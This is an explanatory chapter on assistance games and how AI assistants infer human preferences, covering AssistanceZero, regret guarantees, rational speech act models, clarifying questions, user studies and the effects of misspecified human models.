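The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann human, but it built three times as fast as real people and was the worst at predicting their actions. The pure imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated until it fell behind. Models that combined imitation with search matched people on both measures. When paired with other simulated humans, assistants trained with the combined models generally did best, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst.

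The final assistant, which learned from a combined model, cut the human's actions in simulation from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant trained like a chatbot before RLHF, first to predict human builders and then to imitate an expert helper. This second assistant cut the actions only to 241. It learned to predict builders from 10,000 simulated episodes, but its only examples of how to help came from the nine recorded sessions with a human assistant. AssistanceZero could practise helping a simulated partner on known blueprints, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

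They then ran a study with 16 people, who each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two assistants and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

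This is better evidence than a simulation, because the participants were real people rather than the human model. It shows that a best response to imitated behaviour can also work with people who have not been trained to signal. It doesn't show that the assistant's and the person's strategies were close to the best pair, and the human expert's higher rating suggests they weren't.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same method for chatbots. The messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be $\theta$. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was done. Researchers now train assistants through whole conversations with simulated users, though not necessarily as assistance games. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites a finding that simulators fine-tuned for the role produce better assistants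 than models prompted to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that prompted models tend to be too cooperative, which can make an assistant look better than it is.

### Learning a joint strategy over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee on how close it gets to the best joint strategy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee in July 2026. In their setting, a human and an assistant play the one-round assistance game $T$ times, with rewards between 0 and 1. The human's preference in round $t$ is $\theta^{(t)}$, which may change from round to round.

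They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the players earned and a share $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The best pair of strategies is chosen in hindsight, using the full list of preferences. For $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs. As in the work of Malik and colleagues, the first factor disappears if the human makes her best response to each assistant strategy. The search then covers only the assistant's strategies, each of which assigns one assistant action to each human action.

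The guarantee is for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so over time the players' average reward approaches at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. This guarantee is modest in easy games. In the button game, the best pair earns 1 per round, so the guarantee is about 0.63, while an app that ignores the buttons and always makes the light recipe earns 0.5. If 70% of cooks wanted the light recipe, that app would earn 0.7, which is more than the guarantee.

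The 63% comes from a shortcut that avoids searching through every assistant strategy. The algorithm first lets each button stand for a mixture of dishes, which makes the problem smooth enough to solve quickly. It then draws one dish for each button independently at random from that button's mixture. Suppose there are $k$ buttons, and each gives a weight of $1/k$ to the only dish a cook likes. In the smooth version, she is fully satisfied. After the draws, the probability that no button offers her dish is $(1 - 1/k)^k$, which is 25% with two buttons, 35% with ten, and never more than $1/e$, or about 37%.

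### Why a better share is intractable

In general, a cleverer algorithm could not do much better than this one, though this one can miss the best choice. Suppose an app has two buttons and there are six equally common kinds of cook. Dish A suits kinds 1 to 3, dish B suits kinds 4 to 6, and dish C suits kinds 2 to 5. Offering A and B satisfies everyone, but a designer who starts with C, the most popular dish, can then satisfy at most five kinds.

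Checking every combination is easy with three dishes, but with 1,000 dishes and 50 buttons there are about $10^{85}$ combinations. Finding the best one is a maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to choose $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some $k$ sets cover every element from cases where no $k$ sets cover much more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of them.

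Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game in which the elements are preferences, the sets are assistant actions, and the human has $k$ signals that don't themselves affect the reward. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm could guarantee a share above $1 - 1/e$, with regret that grew at most polynomially with the size of the game and no faster than $T^{1-c}$ in $T$, for some constant $c > 0$. Running the algorithm for enough rounds on random preferences, and checking each strategy pair it produced, would then solve Feige's problem. This procedure would never report full coverage wrongly, and it would detect true full coverage with a fixed positive probability.

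Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm of this one-sided kind (RP = NP), which most complexity theorists doubt. The result concerns the hardest games, so it doesn't rule out near-perfect solutions for a particular recipe app, especially one with few buttons.

### What the human has to do

The main guarantee is that regret grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. A second version of the method requires the players to agree on some things beforehand, but its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

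These rates also omit large factors that depend on the size of the game. If each player has ten actions, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the first bound on the average shortfall drops below 1, the largest possible reward, only after about 100 million rounds. Actual play could be much better than the bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

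For either guarantee to hold, the human has to run an algorithm too. In every round she feeds all her past preferences into the central algorithm, which returns a strategy for each player, and she plays hers. The assistant doesn't see the strategy computed for it. Instead, it keeps a separate learner for each human action, tries out responses and adapts when their rewards change. The method works because the central algorithm rarely changes the strategies it returns, so the assistant has time to adapt.

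This requires unusual discipline from the cook. If her strategy uses red for the light recipe but the app currently answers red with the medium one, she has to keep pressing red until the app learns. A real cook would probably try another button, and the app would then be learning a code she had already abandoned.

In the faster version, the players share a random string of actions and a codebook. When the central algorithm changes strategy, the human plays the string to announce the change and then spells out the assistant's new strategy. With ten buttons, ten recipes and a million rounds, the string takes 12 presses and the new strategy takes 10. The string is long enough that she has at most a one-in-a-million chance of playing it by accident.

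The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which it can't do in most assistance games. A recipe app could ask for a rating after each meal, but a rating is another signal, and the cook might give it carelessly or strategically.

Finally, the sequence of preferences must not depend on how the players behave. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two signals, any pair of learners falls behind the best fixed pair of strategies by at least $T/6$. The guarantee also doesn't cover a cook whose tastes change because of what the app serves her, even though she isn't an adversary.

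### A computed pair and a real person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that computing both strategies centrally assumes the designer can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggested that the computed strategies might still help train people to be better teachers, and left open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

In the button game, all six perfect codes are worth exactly 1, so a solver returns an arbitrary one and reports a value of 1. If a cook doesn't know which code the app uses and picks one of the six at random, she gets the recipe she wants a third of the time. She would do better with an app that ignored her and always made the light recipe, because she would then get the recipe she wants half the time.

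## Spoken and written requests as signals

Unlike the unlabelled red, green and blue buttons, words already have mostly settled meanings. If the cook types "rich", her app can rule out the light recipes without knowing anything about how she chooses her words. It can learn more by inferring why she typed "rich" and not something else.

### What a choice of words adds

Cognitive scientists model this inference with the rational speech acts framework, which has three layers. A literal listener keeps every possibility that fits the dictionary meaning of the utterance. A speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the truth. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work out what such a speaker probably meant. If $\theta$ is what the speaker wants and $u$ is the utterance, the three layers are

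$$P_{L_0}(\theta \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true of } \theta]\; P(\theta)$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid \theta) \propto P_{L_0}(\theta \mid u)^{\beta}$$

$$P_{L_1}(\theta \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Interpreting a request involves the same sequence of literal robot, teaching human and pragmatic robot, but the reasoning starts from the dictionary meanings of words instead of a person acting alone. These meanings provide a starting point even though a word, unlike a block, achieves nothing without a listener.

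*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, which a speaker has to tell apart in one word. Three risottos can follow the same pattern: rich mushroom, rich lemon and light mushroom. Suppose the app considers them equally likely. After "rich", the literal listener gives each of the two rich dishes a probability of 1/2, and after "lemon" it is certain. With $\beta = 1$, the cook's choice of word then has these probabilities:

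| She wants | "rich" | "light" | "mushroom" | "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich mushroom | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rich lemon | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Light mushroom | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If she types "rich", the pragmatic listener assigns the mushroom version a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, because a cook who wanted lemon would more often have typed "lemon". With $\beta = 4$, this probability rises to 0.89. The literal listener's probability stays at 0.5.

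The inference depends on the list of words the app assumes the cook chose from. If the app leaves "lemon" off the list, then in its model a cook who wants the lemon risotto can only type "rich". The probability of mushroom then falls to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the app should make the lemon risotto. Any method that treats a signal as a choice has this problem, but it is worse for language, since nobody can list everything a person might have typed.

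### Instructions and descriptions

The speaker in this basic model only wants the listener to know the truth. A cook wants good dinners, including on later evenings when she isn't there to choose. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, therefore gave the speaker a different aim, to maximise the reward the listener earns over its next $H$ decisions:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}(u)$$

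$U_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward in the situation the speaker can see, and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the average over situations that might come up. The horizon $H$ is how long the listener will act without further advice.

The speaker can give an instruction, which names an action, or a description, which states how much one feature is worth. A literal listener follows an instruction if the named action is available and otherwise acts at random. After a description, it usually picks the option that looks best given the stated value.

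Their game is about picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and being red or solid makes no difference. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The patch is invented, but the totals follow from the rules of the game:

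| Utterance | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | **1.45** | **3.37** | 9.13 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.61 | 3.16 | **10.83** |

The instruction is perfect in the first patch, but later it helps only when another spotted red mushroom turns up, in one patch out of three. The statement about green is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but is the most valuable information in the long run. Instructions are therefore better suited to a robot that someone supervises at every step, and descriptions to one that will act alone.

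To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues asked participants to guide simulated tourists. Participants saw each tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more. The 99 participants left after exclusions each advised 28 tourists by choosing utterances from drop-down menus. Of these participants, 96 used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for the others.

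The researchers then gave these 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners and measured their average reward in later patches, where always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79 and a pragmatic listener that knew the horizon earned 0.93. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed the same horizon for every speaker earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the preferences did best, earning 0.94. It could infer the horizon because an instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the patch in front of her, so the listener should not generalise far from it.

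The model made one wrong prediction, that people would exaggerate when this increased reward. It assumes that speakers care about reward and not about truth. For example, telling a literal listener that spots are worth 2 instead of 1 raises the listener's average reward in later patches from 0.56 to 0.64, because the listener then picks spotted mushrooms more reliably. But participants regularly chose the true statement. They were more honest than their shared interest with the tourist required, and a robot that can rely on this honesty can draw stronger conclusions from descriptions.

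### Requests in people's own words

People choose their own words for real requests, and often give an instruction and describe their preferences at the same time. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies typed requests for flights, such as "one stop that is short". In its example, a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which also happens to be expensive. From the flight alone, a system might infer that she likes JetBlue, high prices, or both. Her wording suggests that she chose the flight for the airline and might still prefer to pay less.

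Their model of the speaker is a mixture of two motives:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \text{flights}) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, \text{flights}) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first term covers words that would get a listener to book the best flight on offer today, and the second covers words that describe the speaker's preferences regardless of which flights are available. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

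They collected 2,568 requests from pairs of online workers. One worker received random weights on eight flight features and typed requests, and the other booked the flights. From each set of requests, the model inferred the weights, then used them to choose among three flights in each of 1,000 new sets. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The model was right 52.8% of the time when it used only the flight each request pointed to, 57.8% when it used only the description, and 59.1% when it used both. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would have given 60.2%.

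The wording of requests was most useful after the first one or two, because people mention their strongest preferences first. Later requests tended to repeat the same features, while each new choice of flight still gave information about all eight.

These accuracy figures are dated, since the system was built on BERT, an early language model. Its component for working out which flight a request meant was right only 74% of the time. A request could be worded in endless ways, and the system handled this by comparing each request with a fixed set of short ones from the training data. The users were also describing preferences the researchers had assigned them, which may be easier to put into words than their own.

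### Whether language models update their beliefs

Today's language models have little trouble understanding a request like "one stop that is short", but a good recommender also has to revise its beliefs about the person as evidence accumulates. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in isolation, with choices as the only signal.

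In their task, a language model books flights for a simulated user over five rounds. Each round it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are 624 possible users, who differ in how much they care about departure time, duration, stops and price. That is few enough to compute the posterior exactly, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the models with a "Bayesian Assistant" that starts with all 624 equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. They tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights after every round:

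| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People playing the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models learned little after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much.

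Training helped a great deal, and imitating the Bayesian Assistant worked better than imitating a teacher who always gave the right answer, even though the Bayesian Assistant is often wrong in early rounds. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant's guesses follow from the evidence so far. The right answer in the first round depends on preferences the model has no information about, so the model can't learn a method from that answer.

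Models trained only on flight recommendations also improved at other tasks, from 36–41% to 59–66% at recommending hotels and from 43–59% to 69–73% at recommending real products in a simulated web shop. The web shop result is more useful because nobody can list every possible preference a shopper might have and run Bayes' rule on the list.

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people play the user. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want similar things from a flight, but they didn't improve over the rounds as the trained models did. Every assistant scored lower than with simulated users, since people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. The trained language models beat the exact Bayesian Assistant. That assistant assumes people choose without error, so one careless choice can make it rule out the user's true preferences.

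All the models in the table have since been replaced by newer ones. Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit from the same training.

### Asking questions of simulated users

An assistant that can talk can ask for evidence instead of waiting for it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant may ask before it acts. Its system, REVOIR, asks only if the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the effort of reading the question and replying, exceeds the value of acting now.

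The buttery recipe from before has even odds of a gain of 2 or a loss of 4. If the app asks whether the cook likes rich food and she answers truthfully, it gains 2 half the time and keeps to the usual dish otherwise, so the question is worth 1. Asking whether her stove is gas or electric might remove just as much uncertainty, but it is worth nothing if the answer wouldn't change the dinner. If she can refuse a proposal without effort or error, asking about rich food adds nothing, because proposing the recipe is also worth 1.

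Because REVOIR can't list every possible intent or sentence, it uses a language model to write down a few guesses about what the user wants, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate the user's answers to candidate questions.

In simulated household cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences using Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR, so asking more questions did not guarantee a better plan.

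In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini produced very few clarifying questions with ordinary prompting, and raising its reasoning effort above the low setting didn't lead to more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking whether it has understood the request.

REVOIR's simulated users know what they want and can say so when asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that real shoppers often don't know what they want. For example, someone who has never heard of lug depth can't say how deep the lugs on her hiking boots should be. In their benchmark, CoShop, each simulated shopper can state some preferences when asked, such as a price limit, but discovers others only when she sees examples, and the rest only after an explanation. The assistant has five turns to talk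 with her, then recommends five items, and she picks one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% on clothes, films or books. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. When the shopper could state every preference on request, GPT-5.2 scored 57.0%, compared with 27.7% on the full task.

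The models rarely explained technical features, so the shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on an explanation. This is partly a result of the simulation's rules, which allow only an explanation to produce those preferences. The program that identified the assistant's questions was also right only 74% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones.

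If Saracay and colleagues are right, shoppers learn part of $\theta$ from the robot. This would be a problem for assistance games as well as for shopping assistants, because the human in an assistance game knows $\theta$ from the start.

Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out, so an assistant that reads only the transcript can't tell a hesitant "fine" from an enthusiastic one. *Hear2Act* (2026) tests spoken assistants on preferences that a simulated user conveys only by tone of voice. It compares a model that hears the recording with one that first writes down the speaker's apparent state and then decides from that note and the transcript.

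### What happens with real people

Simulated users get their preferences and manner of speaking from the researchers or from another language model, so Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could state a preference on all ten without help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation, but any non-empty answer counted, so some may have been guesses. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people choosing between possible assistant replies preferred to be asked about general attributes early in a conversation and to react to specific items later, once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

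The largest test of unstated preferences has models infer them from observation instead of asking questions. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days and had them answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They then asked 54 language models to predict the answers from the logs. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

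| What the model could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person, average of all models | 34.8% |
| Full log, average of all models | 47.2% |
| Full log, best model | 55.0% |
| Log, profile and a vague summary of the survey answers, best model (GPT-6 Astra) | 73.2% |

The last figure, the headline result, overstates what models can infer from behaviour, since the summary comes from the same survey they are trying to predict. The 55% is also somewhat inflated, because about half the events in the logs are synthetic and the researchers planted clues to people's preferences in them. Removing the synthetic events lowered accuracy with the full log by 2 to 11 points in the four models they checked. The first row also accounts for part of the accuracy in the other rows, because a model can do better than chance just by knowing what people usually like.

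People's general statements about themselves may be a weaker signal than they seem. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The stated priorities matched how people perceived the answers, but did little to predict which concrete features, such as length, earned high ratings. Written feedback was more informative: people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation. A robot should therefore give more weight to a specific complaint than to a broad self-description.

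Tests with people also need to check whose preferences the assistant has learned. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people compared generic answers with answers the assistant had personalised for invented personas, and they preferred the personalised ones in 62% of comparisons. This result doesn't show that the assistant had learned the participants' own preferences.

Asking questions can also change how people treat the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that a fitter could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and adapted its answer to the replies. Each person saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks.

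| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They accepted more of both the sound and the faulty recommendations, but the gap between the first two rows stayed about the same (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so they could tell the two kinds apart about as well as the others. The experiment can't show how much of these differences came from being asked and how much from receiving an answer that suited their tastes better.

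Either way, it complicates the choice between acting and deferring. The models of that choice treat the principal's error rate as fixed, but here it depended on what the assistant had done before making its proposal. People were also more likely to miss faults in the parts of the answer that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault there, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

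## When the robot's model of the human is wrong

An assistant has a wrong model of the human if it asks two questions and then assumes that people will check its advice as carefully as before. So does a robot that expects teaching from someone who is just doing the task. No real principal fits any of these models exactly, so it matters how much utility she loses from each kind of error.

### The four pairings

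Milli and Dragan illustrate the two possible mismatches with a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A literal human who doesn't mind the grass takes either route with equal probability, while a teaching human who doesn't mind it always crosses it to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both answers equally likely and then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, while a pragmatic robot lowers it to 0 because a teacher would have crossed the grass. The pragmatic robot therefore infers too much if the human is literal, and the literal robot infers too little if the human is teaching.

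Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff $U$, the four pairings rank as follows, with the human named first:

$$U(\text{teaching, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching, literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, pragmatic})$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof doesn't require the human to play a best response, so the result holds for many kinds of irrational behavior.

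The block-building game shows the sizes involved. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, the literal robot always builds the L, while the pragmatic robot reads a block at the side as a request for the low shape. A literal human who wants the L starts at the side half the time, and then gets the wrong shape. If neither robot makes errors, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
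|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

These averages follow from the rules of the game and appear in neither paper. They fit the ranking, but the ranking doesn't settle which robot to build. It places a teacher with a literal robot (1.6) above a literal human with a pragmatic robot (1.2), so both the human and the robot differ, while a designer chooses only the robot. Here the pragmatic robot averages 0.4 more than the literal robot with a teacher and 0.4 less with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than half of users teach. The required share rises to 78% with a prior of 0.1 and falls to 14% with a prior of 0.3.

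### What people's demonstrations showed

Milli and Dragan's evidence from people supports the literal robot more strongly than their theorem does. They reused the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected on the coloured-tile task in 2016, and had each robot guess each participant's reward function from eight possibilities. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people doing the task than the literal robot did with people showing it.

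Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in some way that hurts the pragmatic robot's performance more than the literal robot's.

Part of the difference arose because some people in the showing group weren't teaching. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

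Milli and Dragan tried to remedy this with a more accurate model of teachers, which blended literal and teaching behaviour. It predicted people's actions much better but did not improve the robot's estimates of their rewards.

They also constructed a small data set in which the human model that better predicts behavior leads the robot to worse inferences. Nine cooks each press a red, green or blue button. Of the three who prefer light food, two press red and one presses green. Of the six who prefer rich food, two press green and four press blue. One human model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the frequencies of green and blue for the cooks who prefer rich food, which makes the observed presses four times less likely. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between the two preferences and sees a green press. With the accurate model, it infers a 50% chance that the cook prefers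 rich food, and with the inaccurate one, 67%. The 67% is correct, since two of the three green presses came from cooks who prefer rich food.

The inaccurate model does better here because its error cancels an error in the robot's prior, which gives half of all cooks a preference for rich food, when two thirds of these cooks have one. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also have given 67%. The warning still applies in practice, because designers rarely know the correct prior, and a model can predict behaviour better by capturing details unrelated to preferences.

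### The reply about control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives her more control over the outcome. They add that a pragmatic robot is less overconfident than a literal one.

The block game supports the first claim. With a prior below 1/3, only the pragmatic robot lets the human get either shape, provided she knows which placement signals which shape. A literal human doesn't know this, so she earns 1.2 instead of 1.6 even though she has more control. Milli and Dragan's ranking is compatible with her having more control, because it is based on what she does achieve rather than what she could.

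The claim about overconfidence is weaker, because in the grass example the pragmatic robot is the overconfident one. It becomes certain that grass is forbidden when a literal human happens to take the pavement.

Someone who kept getting the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot might learn to start on top, whereas they would have nothing useful to learn with the literal robot. This is the best argument for the pragmatic robot, but neither paper tests it. The people in Milli and Dragan's data never saw a robot respond to them, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not simulate a human who departs from their model. The evidence favours a literal reading when a robot learns from a recorded demonstration and then acts alone, but the question is open for a robot that people use every day.

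### Preferences and biases in the same behaviour

Literal and teaching humans both choose sensibly given their aims, but real people have systematic biases. A robot that doesn't know what those biases are must infer them and the person's preferences from the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

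They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns her reward function into actions. The robot sees only the result, $p(R)$. Suppose a cook picks the richer of two dishes 88% of the time. At least three descriptions fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Picks the richer dish |
|---|---|---|
| Rich food, by 2 | Boltzmann, $\beta = 1$ | 88% |
| Light food, by 2 | Boltzmann, $\beta = -1$ | 88% |
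| No preference | By habit | 88% |

A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick what she likes less. Watching her longer won't show which of the three descriptions is right, because they all predict the same choices. In fact, every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because for any reward, some planner produces that behaviour.

A robot that assumes nothing about the planner can't limit its losses by being cautious either. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour. If each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her, the wrong choice can leave her 2 worse off, and choosing by coin toss can still leave her 1 worse off on average.

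When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds only a few characters, so the second row of the table is about as simple as the first. The third row is simpler still, because a planner that just lists what she does needs no reward function. The true description is probably longer, since it has to include the strength of each of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim without proving it, and the other claims depend on using a reasonable programming language.

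Most people would dismiss the second row at once, but only because they assume others usually choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It rules out the second row here, but it isn't always enough to determine which row is correct.

In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her choice is rational in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites. Seeing her play when she knew Bob's cards would help the robot tell them apart, but only if it assumed that she acted sensibly on that knowledge.

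Behaviour can still rule out a human model if no reward function makes the model fit. When more than one model fits, behaviour can't show which is right, so designers have to choose on other grounds, such as psychology or what people say about themselves.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

The usual model assumes that people are rational apart from random errors. Suppose hungry cooks almost always take the richer of two samples, 95% of the time if they prefer rich food and 90% if they prefer light food, but the robot still uses the likelihoods from the first example, 90% and 30%. After five rich choices in a row, it puts the probability that the cook prefers rich food at 0.996. It makes the buttery recipe, which could gain 2 or lose 4, and expects a gain of nearly 2.

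The correct probability is only 0.57, and the expected change is −0.6. A robot that ignored all five choices would have kept to the usual dish and done better.

Chan and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. They created biased humans by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation at a time, such as the odds of good outcomes for optimists or the weight of later rewards for short-sighted people. A robot that treated these humans as rational but noisy could do worse than one that kept its prior. A robot given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

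When the robot had exactly the right model of the human, bias often helped it infer what the human wanted, as with the short-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind except loss aversion, the robot learned more at some strength of the bias than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. Hunger, by contrast, makes cooks with different tastes act alike, so even a robot that modelled it perfectly would learn little from their choices.

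### When small errors stay small

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a robot's model of the human do no harm when the robot has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often the human takes each action. If the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, any error in that assumption can mislead it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice can be wrong about that and still identify her best actions, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

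The wrong noise formula therefore can't change which dish this robot considers best, but it can change how the robot ranks gambles, as it did for the recipe that came out well 18% of the time. The robot can be sure of ranking every possible strategy correctly only if its sole error is in $\beta$. With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred utilities, so the ranking stays the same. In the paperclip game, the robot saw a single signal, and a wrong $\beta$ could change its recommendation.

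The robot also needs to know how much the human discounts the future. Suppose a dish affects the cook's enjoyment today and tomorrow, and her choices show that she values it at 1 in total. She discounts tomorrow by a factor of 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.91. All of these utilities fit what it has seen:

| Today | Tomorrow | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 911 | −1000 | 1 | 11 |
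| −909 | 1000 | 1 | −9 |

If the robot settled on the last row and later planned with her actual discount factor, it would not make a dish she likes. The error in the discount factor is tiny, but the large rewards cancel each other only under the wrong factor.

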